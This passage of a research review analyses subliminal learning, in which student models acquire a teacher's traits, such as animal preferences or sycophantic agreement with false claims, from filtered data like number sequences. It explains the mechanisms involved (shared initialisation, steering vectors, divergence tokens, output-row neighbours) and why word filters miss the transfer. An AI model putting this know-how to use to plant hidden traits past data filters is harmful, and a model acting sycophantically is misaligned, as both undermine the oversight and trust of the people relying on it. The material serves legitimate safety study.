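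A teacher made with a system prompt, like the owl teacher, has no displacement $\Delta_T$ for the student to follow, but the gradient argument may still roughly apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that adding a fixed vector to the model's activations reproduces much of such a prompt's effect. Adding the vector is equivalent to changing a bias, which is a kind of weight, so a prompted teacher can be treated roughly as a copy with slightly different weights.

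Sampling does less damage to the argument than one might expect. With soft labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at one position is $p_S - p_T$, the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. With a sampled token $y$ it is $p_S - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Averaged over the teacher's possible choices, $e_y$ equals $p_T$, so

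$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[p_S - e_y\big] = p_S - p_T.$$

Sampling from the teacher's own probabilities therefore adds noise to the student's gradient but does not bias it. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats transfer from full distributions as expected and transfer from sampled tokens as needing explanation. The averaging argument only partly explains the latter, because it does not show that 10,000 examples are enough for a faint signal to stand out from the noise. Filtering can introduce a bias, because the student then learns only from the teacher outputs that pass the filter. A control student whose data went through the same filter should share much of that bias.

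### A kernel that connects the two outputs

The theorem describes a movement in weight space. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of that movement on the output where the trait appears. It studies digit classifiers in which the teacher learns to classify images and the student learns only to imitate the teacher's auxiliary outputs, called ghost outputs, on random noise. A matrix $W_z$ maps the hidden features to the class scores, and a matrix $W_h$ maps the same features to the auxiliary outputs.

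The link between a noise input $x_u$ and an image $x_o$ is a kernel $K(x_o, x_u)$. It measures how far a weight change that alters the features of one input also alters the features of the other. If the teacher has taken one step on the image, at learning rate $\eta_T$, and the student takes one step on the noise, at rate $\eta$, the student's class scores for the image change by

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \big(-\nabla_z \ell_T\big), \qquad M = W_z\, K(x_o, x_u)\, W_h^\top.$$

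The vector $-\nabla_z \ell_T$ is the change in scores that would reduce the teacher's loss fastest. A matrix of the form $MM^\top$ is positive semi-definite, so multiplying a vector by it never gives a result that points against the original vector. The change in the student's scores therefore cannot point against the change that would reduce the teacher's loss fastest. In the one-value example, $M = 2 \times 1 \times (-0.5) = -1$ and $MM^\top = 1$.

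Two further predictions follow from this version. First, $MM^\top$ can pass on at most as many independent directions as there are auxiliary outputs, so very few outputs should limit transfer. Consistent with this, *zroe1's Shortform*, an online note that describes its ideas as speculative, reports that the student's last hidden layer gained roughly as many new directions as there were auxiliary outputs in its training. Second, transfer requires a nonzero kernel, so inputs that depend on the same weights as the trait should work better than inputs that do not.

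Li and colleagues tested both predictions in Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher prompted to love cats. In one experiment, the student copied only some of the 3,584 coordinates of the teacher's final hidden vector. With one coordinate, it named the cat about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for the untrained model. With two to five coordinates the rate was 50% to 63%, and with 500 it was about 88%, close to the teacher's. In another, they varied the prompts the teacher responded to. The student named the cat 90.8% of the time after training on number sequences, 63.1% on replies to strings of random words, and 34.3% on answers to medical questions.

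They attribute this order to the wider range of features that random inputs activate, but the three datasets also differed in other ways. The medical answers came from only 30 questions, so the student saw far less variety. For the two kinds of text, the filter rejected only replies containing "cat" or "cats", so mentions of kittens could have passed. Such mentions would have raised the rate for text, so they cannot explain why numbers did best, but they make the gap between the two kinds of text hard to interpret.

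Li and colleagues also call a shared start a strict prerequisite for transfer. In their digit classifiers, students reached 75% accuracy with a shared start and 9.5%, about chance, without one. But their derivation assumes equal starting weights, so it can't show what happens without them, and the comparison doesn't identify which of the starting weights mattered. Brockers and colleagues found transfer between classifiers with different hidden layers, which contradicts the claim that transfer always requires a shared start.

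### Weak alignment over many steps

The guarantee covers only the student's first step, because after that the student no longer has the teacher's starting weights. To extend their account to longer training, Li and colleagues divide the change in the student's score for an image into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's earlier steps on the same image and keeps the form $MM^\top$. The second comes from drift in the Jacobians during training, and the third from the teacher's steps on other images. They argue that the first part, which has a fixed sign, accumulates, while the other two act as noise that averages out.

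This cannot be the whole explanation, because the reported accuracy is on test images that the teacher never trained on. The part with the guaranteed sign comes from earlier steps on the same image, so it is missing here. Whatever the student learns about a test image must come from the teacher's steps on other images, so those steps cannot be pure noise. Presumably a step on one handwritten 7 helps with other 7s, as it does in ordinary training.

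In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured gradient alignment directly. They trained digit classifiers from 100 seeds, with each teacher and student sharing initial weights, and had the students imitate three auxiliary outputs on noise. At every step they compared the gradient of the student's imitation loss with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, an angle of 89.6 degrees.

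Alignment this weak can still add up over the roughly 295 steps that the training settings imply. If each step had a cosine of 0.0075 with one fixed direction and were otherwise random, the components along that direction would accumulate while the random parts largely cancelled, and the total displacement would have a cosine of about $0.0075 \times \sqrt{295} \approx 0.13$ with that direction. This simplifies real training, where the best direction changes as the student's weights change.

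To test whether the alignment causes the transfer, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the imitation gradient $g$ pointed the same way as the classification gradient $g_c$, they subtracted the shared component:

$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c$$

The students imitated the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but their average accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, which is chance. This is good evidence that the small aligned component matters. However, the intervention removed the component only on steps where it helped with the task and left it in on steps where it hurt, so it also pushed the students away from the task. This probably contributed to the marked rise in their classification loss, and the drop in accuracy may therefore overstate how much of the transfer the aligned component explains.

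Temporarily weakening the alignment did not stop the transfer. Kitkana and Arora added a penalty that kept the student's auxiliary outputs near their starting values. They applied it at full strength for the first of five passes through the data, then let it fade. Alignment fell during the first pass, and the students learned more slowly at first but still reached 49% accuracy.

### Plain gradient descent and Adam

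The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. With Adam, the sign of the inner product is no longer guaranteed. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. In the example with two hidden values, it would lower $u$ and raise $v$ equally, so the inner product with the teacher's change would be zero instead of positive.

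Blank and colleagues, though, found that language models acquired the trait when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and two other open models on numbers generated by teachers with a system prompt. The gradients had a small but consistent component along the direction the prompt shifts the model's activations, much as one would expect from the theorem. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without transferring the trait. Blank and colleagues cite other work in which it did transfer the trait after the training settings were tuned, but they could not reproduce that result.

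They trace the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose gradients are so large that they dominate every step. When they froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave the rest a single learning rate, plain gradient descent did transfer the trait in Qwen. The ordinary gradient therefore contained the useful signal, and Adam helped by keeping a few large gradients from overwhelming it.

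## Tests on small image classifiers and what has to match

The gradient argument guarantees transfer only while teacher and student have equal weights. When their weights differ, the student's step may move it toward the teacher or away from it, so researchers need experiments to find out which parts of the two networks have to match. Small classifiers of handwritten digits suit these experiments because training takes only minutes and researchers can replace the weights of one layer while leaving the others unchanged.

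### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues built a network that takes the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and produces $10 + m$ outputs. Ten outputs are scores for the digits 0 to 9. The other $m$, 50 in the standard version, are auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.

The teacher starts from random weights and trains for five passes through MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Its loss includes only the ten digit scores, but its auxiliary outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts as a copy of the untrained teacher and learns to reproduce the trained teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, a label or a digit score, yet it classifies real digits well. With enough auxiliary outputs, it comes close to the teacher's accuracy.

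Hinton and colleagues had already found that a student could learn to recognise 3s without seeing any during distillation. But their student saw other digits and copied the teacher's scores for them, whereas this student sees no digits and gets none of the teacher's scores for them.

The student also learns its teacher's particular way of labelling digits. Madl trained teachers on scrambled labels that gave each digit the name of another. Their students, which shared the teachers' starting weights, picked up the scrambled labelling from noise. A general improvement in recognising shapes would not explain this.

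Li and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer and found that the student's learning happens in that layer. When only the hidden layer could change, the student reached 73.11% accuracy, almost as high as when all its weights could change. When only the weights of the auxiliary outputs could change, accuracy stayed at 8.37%, the same as without distillation, because those weights don't affect the digit scores. Random noise worked better than real digits as training input, while constant images and images with shuffled pixels did worse than real digits or failed.

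### Different starting weights and behavioural matching

Cloud and colleagues varied the optimiser, the input images and the student's starting weights. Giving the student its own random weights stopped the effect. Training such a student to copy the untrained teacher's auxiliary outputs before distillation partly restored the effect.

More cloning raised accuracy, but it levelled off at about 37%, and lower when the cloning used digit images instead of noise. Cloud and colleagues think it probably levelled off because the student in this test had only three auxiliary outputs to imitate. Kitkana and Arora's students also imitated three outputs but shared their teachers' starting weights, and they averaged 55%. If the two set-ups are comparable, cloning recovered more than half of the improvement over chance that shared starting weights give.

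The student's architecture mattered much less. Cloud and colleagues tried two other activation functions, one more or one fewer hidden layer, half or double the width, and a version without biases. After cloning, students recovered some of the effect largely regardless of these changes.

### Separating the two output heads

These comparisons replaced all the student's starting weights at once. Brockers and colleagues instead replaced them part by part. They treat the last layer as two separate heads that read the same vector $z$ of 256 hidden values:

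$$\text{digit scores} = \Omega_C\, z + b_C, \qquad \text{auxiliary outputs} = \Omega_A\, z + b_A$$

The teacher's training changes its hidden layers and its class head, $\Omega_C$, but leaves its auxiliary head, $\Omega_A$, at its random starting values. The student's training changes its hidden layers and auxiliary head but not its class head, so the student classifies digits with an untrained class head.

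This can work because the rows of the teacher's class head usually change direction very little during training. The ten rows, one for each digit, start out nearly perpendicular to one another. Training moves the hidden vectors for each digit towards that digit's row, and the rows then mostly change in length. The rows of the student's untrained class head therefore still point in roughly the same directions as the teacher's, so the student's head can classify hidden vectors that resemble the teacher's.

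Brockers and colleagues gave new random weights to one part of the student at a time and repeated each test with 20 seeds. New weights in either hidden layer, or in both, weakened transfer but did not prevent it if there were enough auxiliary outputs. A new auxiliary head severely weakened transfer. A new class head reduced accuracy to chance, however many auxiliary outputs the student imitated.

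They also prove that a student with an independent random class head must average 10% accuracy. The student's training does not depend on its class head, and the ten rows of a random head are equally likely to be in any order. For any image, the highest-scoring row is therefore equally likely to carry each of the ten labels. This holds even if the student has copied the teacher's hidden vectors perfectly.

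Brockers and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on compatible output heads and does not require a closely matched initialisation. Their experiment rules out the claim that all the starting weights have to match. But the teacher and student still shared part of their random initialisation, because each of the two heads started with the same random weights in both models. In the standard network, which has ten auxiliary outputs, the two heads contain 5,140 of the 271,892 weights, or just under 2%.

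### From one hidden value to 256

The one-value network from the gradient argument shows why matching the auxiliary head matters more than matching the hidden starting point. The trained teacher has $u = 1.2$ and an auxiliary weight of −0.5, so its auxiliary output is −0.6. If a student starts at $u = 1$ with an auxiliary weight of +0.5, its first step reduces $u$ to 0.45, further from the teacher's 1.2.

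Now suppose the student has the teacher's auxiliary weight but starts at $u = 0.4$. Its auxiliary output is −0.2, and its gradient is $(-0.2 + 0.6) \times (-0.5) = -0.2$. One step at rate 1 moves $u$ to 0.6, towards the teacher's value.

Each further step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The second student approaches $u = 1.2$, and its trait output, $2u$, approaches the teacher's 2.4. The student with the wrong auxiliary weight approaches $u = -1.2$ and a trait output of −2.4. Both students end up reproducing the teacher's auxiliary output, but only the second student acquires the teacher's trait.

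Much of the second student's early progress only brings it closer to the untrained teacher. A control student that imitated the untrained teacher, with its auxiliary output of −0.5, would move from 0.4 to 0.55 in its first step. But the control would settle at $u = 1$ and a trait output of 2.0, so the full effect of the teacher's training, a difference of 0.4, reaches the student in the end.

In the one-value network, a single auxiliary output determines $u$ exactly, but ten auxiliary outputs cannot determine a layer's 256 hidden values, because many different hidden vectors produce the same ten numbers. The student only has to match the teacher in the directions that affect the auxiliary outputs. Brockers and colleagues show that $m$ random directions out of $d$ capture, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of the signal for each digit. This fraction is about 4% for ten auxiliary outputs and 20%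 for 50, which explains why students with new hidden layers need many auxiliary outputs.

The effect of a mismatched head also depends on the layer's width. With one hidden value, a head with the wrong sign moves the student in the opposite direction. In 256 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/16, so an unrelated auxiliary head mostly moves the student in irrelevant directions.

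The example also treats $u$ as a number that training can set directly, whereas a real network computes its hidden values from an image. A student might match the teacher on noise and still compute quite different hidden values for a handwritten 7.

### How much the hidden layers can differ

How well a student that matches its teacher on noise images also classifies digits depends partly on the student's capacity. Brockers and colleagues varied the width of the student's first hidden layer in a setup where student and teacher shared only the two heads. Narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's outputs. Very wide students fitted the noise images they trained on but did poorly on new noise, and most failed to learn the digits. Students with roughly the teacher's capacity did best.

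Transfer also occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than its teacher, and even when the student was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The convolutional student had 337,620 weights, and its teacher, a fully connected network with three hidden layers, had 337,684. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel did not reliably activate the filters, so the researchers used noise with smooth patches, which gave higher accuracy.

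The strongest result comes from two fully connected networks with unrelated random hidden layers but the same two heads. The student averaged 96.82% accuracy on real digits, compared with 96.86% for the teacher. It imitated 500 auxiliary outputs on five million noise images, while the standard experiment used ten outputs and 300,000 images. The researchers also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head to keep both heads identical across the two networks.

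The auxiliary outputs are 500 random readings of only 256 hidden values, so they contain enough information to reconstruct the teacher's entire final hidden vector. The student is in effect learning the teacher's whole representation of each noise image, in the teacher's coordinates. Independently trained networks normally use different coordinates, as the work on aligning their weights showed, but shared heads prevent that here. The result shows how much can pass between unrelated hidden layers under favourable conditions, but it is not typical of distillation.

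This result also goes beyond the researchers' own theory. They conclude that good performance requires both a shared auxiliary head and similar starting weights in the hidden layers, yet this student nearly equalled its teacher without similar starting weights in those layers.

Adding auxiliary outputs cannot fully make up for too few noise images, or the reverse. In networks that shared all their starting weights, a single auxiliary output gave about 83% accuracy with the best number of noise images, but accuracy fell with more images. With only 1,000 images per pass, adding auxiliary outputs raised accuracy to at most about 29%. Harder tasks also need a stronger signal. On a larger set of handwritten characters, the students' accuracy fell much faster than the teachers' as the number of classes rose.

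### When identical starting weights are not enough

Brockers and colleagues also found that transfer can fail even when teacher and student start with identical weights. They varied the width of the last hidden layer in both networks. As the layer grew, the teacher's accuracy soon stopped changing, but the student's rose and then collapsed when the layer was very wide. A shared random initialisation is therefore not sufficient for transfer over a full training run. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the student's first step.

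The collapse happens mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifts during training. One part of the head's gradient pulls it towards the teacher's head and grows in proportion to the number of noise images, $N$. The rest is random and grows with $\sqrt{dN}$, where $d$ is the layer's width. Making the layer 16 times as wide therefore makes the random part four times as large relative to the first part. Freezing the student's auxiliary head greatly reduced the collapse. Freezing only the teacher's class head did not prevent it, and some loss remained even with both heads frozen.

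To see how closely the auxiliary heads have to match, the researchers added random noise of standard deviation $\delta$ to each weight in the student's head before distillation. They predict that, for small $\delta$, the cosine between the student's and the teacher's weight changes falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}, \qquad r = \delta\sqrt{\frac{d}{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the average squared length of a row of the auxiliary head, about 1/3 in their networks. For $d = 256$ and $\delta = 0.02$, $r$ is about 0.55 and the cosine keeps 87% of its value. At $\delta = 0.0625$, the largest size a weight can have at the start, it would keep only half. The measurements followed this curve well for the first hidden layer, but alignment in the second fell faster than predicted.

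Training can partly repair a mismatch in the student's auxiliary head if the student's hidden layers started out like the teacher's, but it cannot repair the class head, which receives no gradient. Still, a small error in the class head changes few answers when the correct digit has a clear lead over the others, so accurate students tolerated larger errors.

### Predicting transfer from the first step

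Even with identical starting weights and well-matched heads, the amount of transfer depends on the noise. Madl predicts this amount from coverage, which is the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's displacement. He calculates it over the hidden-layer weights only. The calculation requires the trained teacher and a sample of noise, but no trained student.

The 54 kinds of noise in his experiment came from five families, which differed in properties such as average brightness and the balance of fine and coarse detail. The rank correlation between coverage and the student's accuracy was 0.95, and it stayed at 0.91 or above when Madl left out any one family, so it did not depend on a single family.

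Coverage also predicted accuracy with an average error of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 14.9 for always guessing the mean. How well students imitated the teacher's auxiliary outputs did not help predict their accuracy on digits (rank correlation −0.13), so a student can copy those outputs well and still learn little about digits.

Madl then chose five new kinds of noise and predicted the students' accuracy before training any of them. The average error was 5.9 points. One of the five contained only fine detail. Its coverage of 0.056 implied an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. Madl had expected this noise to transfer little, because digits are mostly smooth shapes, but attributes the result to the fact that recognising digits depends on edges and strokes, which are fine detail. A coverage of 0.056 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, so a student can learn most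 of the task from a first step that is nearly perpendicular to the teacher's change.

The relationship was weaker in a small transformer that classified images from patches, where the rank correlation was 0.45.

When teacher and student started from different seeds, the first update had no positive component along the teacher's displacement. Madl took this to mean that the students would fail, and they did score at chance. But the students' class heads also came from a different seed than the teacher's, so the proof by Brockers and colleagues implies an average accuracy of 10% whatever the hidden layers learned. The result is therefore consistent with the prediction from coverage but is only weak evidence for it.

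### Which layers each study changed

Li and colleagues report that transfer "fails completely" without a shared initialisation. Brockers and colleagues, who changed a different part of the student, say a matched initialisation is unnecessary.

| Study | Hidden layers | Auxiliary head | Class head | Student's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | 75.16% |
| Li and colleagues | New | New | New | 9.52% |
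| Madl | New | New | New | Chance |
| Brockers and colleagues | New | Same | Same | Up to 96.82% |
| Brockers and colleagues | Same | New | Same | Severely reduced |
| Brockers and colleagues | Same | Same | New | Chance |

The high accuracy in the fourth row shows that the hidden layers can start from unrelated weights, but only when the heads are shared. A new class head alone reduces average accuracy to chance, so the failures in the second and third rows do not show that the hidden layers have to match.

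The partial success of behavioural cloning is harder to explain. Cloud and colleagues describe the cloning as matching the untrained teacher's auxiliary outputs. If it matched only those outputs, neither the cloning nor the later distillation would have changed the student's class head. A student with its own random class head should then have averaged 10% accuracy, not 37%.

A few students could do better by luck. If a student's hidden vectors separated the ten digits perfectly, an unrelated class head would in effect shuffle the digits' labels at random, and about one student in 50 would get at least four labels right. The 37% might come from a few such students, or the students' class heads may have been tied to the teacher's, for example if the cloning also covered the digit scores. Until this is clear, the result is weak evidence that matching auxiliary outputs alone can replace shared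 weights.

Scoring at chance also does not prove that a student with entirely new weights learned nothing from its teacher. Brockers and colleagues expect such a student to learn a randomly rotated version of the teacher's representation. If they are right, its hidden vectors might still separate the digits, but its class head would read them in the wrong coordinates. Training a new class head on those vectors with labelled digits would test this. The test would also need a control student that had imitated an untrained teacher, because even random hidden layers give a newly trained class head some usable information.

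## What carries a trait from one language model to another

In the digit classifiers, a student could learn from its teacher only if their output heads matched. A language model has one output head, the unembedding matrix, with a row for every token in its vocabulary. If two models use the same tokeniser, each row represents the same token in both. Some traits might therefore pass to any student that uses the teacher's tokeniser, while others might depend on internal weights that only copies of one base model share.

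Researchers identify a carrier by removing a candidate, such as tokens from the training data, a direction from the activations, or a relationship between rows of the output matrix, and checking whether transfer stops. More than one of these removals can stop the same trait from transferring, because a signal in the data has to change the student's internal computation before it affects the student's answers. Several of the proposed carriers are therefore compatible with one another.

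### The tokens where teachers disagree

A teacher model that prefers owls and one that prefers cats continue most number sequences the same way. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi and colleagues, attributes trait transfer to divergence tokens, the tokens at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving these tokens out of the student's loss eliminates the transfer.

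A measure from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, helps explain how so few tokens could matter. For a response $r$ to a request $p$, they define a preference gap, which in its simplest form is

$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}, p).$$

The gap is a sum over the tokens in the response. If the owl prompt raises one token's probability from 0.30 to 0.50, that token adds $\log(0.50/0.30) \approx 0.51$. A token whose probability rises from 0.89 to 0.90 adds about 0.011, so 46 such tokens add about as much. When the owl teacher writes the responses, the expected gap equals the KL divergence between the teacher's prompted and neutral distributions. It is therefore positive whenever the prompt changes the distribution, even if no response mentions an owl.

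Divergence tokens are part of the teacher's data, so any student can train on them, but students may respond to them differently. On this account, the data strengthens a student's preference for owls only if an owl prompt would also make the responses in that data more probable in the student. A copy of the teacher's base model meets this condition when training begins, but a different model may not. Liu and colleagues report much weaker transfer between different models, even when they chose the examples with the largest gaps in the student.

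A sample's gap only weakly predicts how one training step on it will affect the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27 on sets of 1,000 samples. Liu and colleagues also sorted samples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. They interpret this as a weak signal accumulating over training. But averaging over a group also cancels noise, so the higher correlation is not due to accumulation alone.

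### A direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measure the teacher's vector by giving the untrained model the same number prompts $x$ with two different system prompts and averaging the difference in activations:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

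They obtain $v_{\text{student}}$ by comparing the student's activations with the untrained model's, using the neutral prompt for both. This vector became steadily more aligned with the teacher's as training went on. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1.

The main test removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the activations of a teacher prompted to prefer cats while it generated numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference, although the teacher still had its system prompt. Adding the vector to a model without that prompt produced numbers that transmitted the preference. In a trained student, resetting the component along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the untrained model's value removed more than half of the trait. A single direction therefore accounts for much but not all of the effect.

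A student can learn this direction from numbers because the vector changes which numbers the model is likely to produce, as well as which animals. When Blank and colleagues added half of $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the original Qwen2.5-7B at one position in the text, its loss on the cat teacher's numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the full system prompt. A student that learns the vector predicts the numbers better, and its answers about animals change as a side effect.

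This account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more often untrained Qwen named an animal when steered with that animal's vector, the more often the student named it after training ($\rho = 0.75$). Neither steering nor training had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Students also learned random vectors that corresponded to no recognisable trait. In some apparent failures of transfer, the student may therefore have learned the teacher's vector, even though that vector had little effect on its answers.

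A direction learned in one model may be meaningless in another, because separately trained models use different coordinates. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured how well it predicted text from the other model's teacher for that trait. Each model's vectors helped most reliably on its own text, and OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Steering did help two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, predict each other's numbers.

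They also trained each model on the other's numbers. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target animal, with the untrained student's rate in brackets.

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 1.2 (2.0) | 5.2 (10.1) | 2.6 (8.4) |
| Qwen to OLMo | 1.7 (1.5) | 13.2 (11.9) | 6.2 (11.3) |

The largest increase was 1.3 percentage points. Comparing students with untrained models, rather than with control students trained on neutral numbers, could hide a small transfer. Still, these increases are far smaller than the effect within one model, where Qwen's rate for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%.

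The cat teacher's numbers did not transmit the preference to other sizes of Qwen2.5 either. For students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. These students share a developer and a tokeniser with the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

### Students of prompted and steered teachers

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by Hadley and Gultepe, disputes the claim that students of prompted teachers learn a steering vector. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers gave some teachers a system prompt and steered others by adding a vector. In students of the steered teachers, the change in activations closely matched that vector, and the match peaked at the layer where the researchers added it. Students of the prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they acquired their teachers' preference about as strongly or more so.

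Hadley and Gultepe then froze the student's weights and trained only one vector, which was added to its activations. Training this vector on the steered teachers' numbers transferred the preference, but training it on the prompted teachers' numbers did not do so reliably.

The two groups may disagree partly because they defined the vector differently. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the effect of the system prompt that told the teacher to love the animal. Talking about cats and preferring cats could involve different directions. This does not explain why Hadley and Gultepe's trained vector failed, since training could have found any direction. But they trained it at only one layer, whereas Blank and colleagues added Qwen's student vector at every layer to reproduce the trait. A system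 prompt affects activations throughout the network, so a vector at one layer may be too limited to imitate it. The two groups also relied mainly on different models.

### Neighbours in the output vocabulary

In 2025 Zur and colleagues proposed instead that traits pass through "token entanglement", a link between tokens' probabilities that arises in the output head. They argued that a model with many more tokens than hidden dimensions cannot adjust every token's probability independently, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of a number such as "087". Training on that number could then raise the probability of "owl".

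Entanglement does not seem to explain the owl experiment. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred when the student trained only on tokens not entangled with it. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a preference for cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training simply made the word more likely, it would probably appear there too.

Output rows do matter when a student imitates the teacher's full probabilities. The logit of token $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is its row in the output matrix and $h$ is the final hidden vector. If training changes $h$ by $\Delta h$, the logit changes by

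$$\Delta z_i = w_i \cdot \Delta h.$$

Suppose the row for "eight" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "seven" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. A student that learns to say "eight" more often might move its hidden vector by $(2, 0)$, which raises the logit of "eight" by 2. The logit of "seven" also rises, by 1.6, although "seven" appears nowhere in the loss. The probability of "seven" relative to a token whose logit did not change is now about five times as high.

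Madl tested this with teachers fine-tuned to favour one token, such as "seven". The students imitated their teachers' probabilities on sequences of random tokens, but he left the favoured token out of the comparison. The probability the students gave that token on ordinary prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5 in Pythia-410M and to 0.6 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The other tokens that rose most tended to have rows in the output matrix similar to the favoured token's. For "seven", they were other number words, such as "eight" and "nine".

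Madl then removed from the token's row everything it had in common with its nearest neighbours. In the two-dimensional example, this would change the row for "seven" to $(0, 0.6)$, and moving the hidden vector by $(2, 0)$ would no longer change the score for "seven". In Pythia-410M, the token's probability fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The edited model predicted ordinary text as well as before and could still learn the preference when he trained it on the token directly. In Pythia-6.9B, the edit reduced the probability from 0.54 to 0.0000004.

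This edit also shortens the token's row, which could by itself make the token less likely. Madl therefore left the row unchanged and removed the token's neighbours from the student's loss. The favoured token's final probability was 0.49 with all the neighbours included, 0.33 without the nearest five, 0.21 without the nearest 20 and 0.03 without the nearest 100. Removing the same number of random tokens of similar frequency made no difference. In another test, he used no trained teacher and only raised the neighbours' target probabilities, and the favoured token's probability rose to as much as 0.13.

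These experiments are easier to explain than the owl experiment, because the student's targets are related in meaning to the trait. The neighbours of "owl" include other spellings of the word and "eagle". Madl acknowledges that he hides only the exact token and the rest of the data is not neutral. His results show that a student can learn a preference for a word even when that word is removed from its training targets, but they do not explain how training on numbers could pass on a preference for owls.

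He also tried number sequences, with a favourite digit as the trait. When he left the digit out of the loss, its probability rose to 0.017, about 110 times its original value, and editing its row removed the effect. The digit's neighbours were mostly other numbers, which appear in the training data. When the trait is an animal and the sampled output is only numbers, the animal's closest neighbours never appear as correct answers in the student's training data.

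### Students from other base models

Madl repeated the token experiments with students from different base models. One was Pythia-410M-deduped, which has the same architecture as Pythia-410M but was trained on the same text with duplicates removed. In all eight comparisons, it acquired the preference at least as strongly as a copy of the teacher's own base did. Yet coverage, the measure that predicted transfer in digit classifiers, was only 0.07 for this student, compared with 0.29 for the shared base.

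Madl calls this pair a clean test of initialisation, but elsewhere he describes the deduplicated model as a "same-seed" sibling, so it is unclear whether the two models began with the same random weights. If they did, the result rules out only the need for a common base model. Comparing the two models' weights at step 0 might not settle the question, because Tang and colleagues found that Pythia's released step 0 weights can be misleading.

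A clearer test used a student built from RedPajama-INCITE-3B, an independently trained model. It is much larger than the teacher's base, Pythia-410M, so the two cannot have started with the same random weights, though they use the same tokeniser. The student's final probability for the favoured token averaged 0.58 across twelve tokens, compared with 0.53 for a student with the teacher's own base. Transfer succeeded even though RedPajama also differs in training data and architecture, so this kind of trait can pass between models that share neither a base model nor initial random weights.

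The likely reason is that models trained on similar text learn similar relations between tokens. For Pythia-410M and the version trained on deduplicated data, the lists of a token's 40 nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.66 (the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either), so about 32 of the 40 were the same. The overlap between Pythia and RedPajama was similar, at 0.68. This fits the "Aristotelian" version of the platonic representation hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which items are near each other.

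A trait can pass even between models with different tokenisers if researchers supply a way to translate between their outputs. Madl fitted a map between the output spaces of Pythia and Qwen2.5-3B, using tokens spelled identically in both vocabularies. The effect on the student was about 40% as large as with a shared tokeniser. Because Madl had to build the map, this does not show that such transfer would occur in ordinary training.

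### A behaviour carried by the network body

Some behaviours depend much less on vocabulary neighbours. Madl fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B to be sycophantic, so that it agreed with users' factual claims even when they were false. He then trained copies of the original model, the students, to imitate this teacher on prompts containing such claims, leaving words of agreement and correction out of the loss. To exclude a general increase in agreement, he measured how much more the students' agreement rose for false claims than for true ones.

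The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy effect. Removing the neighbours of the agreement and correction words reduced this only to 59%, whereas the same treatment had nearly eliminated the preference for a single token. Training with weights stored at low precision also barely reduced the sycophancy, although it cut the single-token preference in Pythia from 0.51 to 0.04.

Madl also combined parts of trained students with parts of the original model. A student's inner layers with the original output matrix were still fully sycophantic, while the student's output matrix on the original inner layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the behaviour is in the inner layers, which he calls the network body. However, the test does not distinguish sycophancy from token preferences, because a student's inner layers also kept a preference for "seven" when he reattached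 the original output matrix. Training changes the body in both cases, but only a token preference depends on neighbouring output rows to affect the model's answers.

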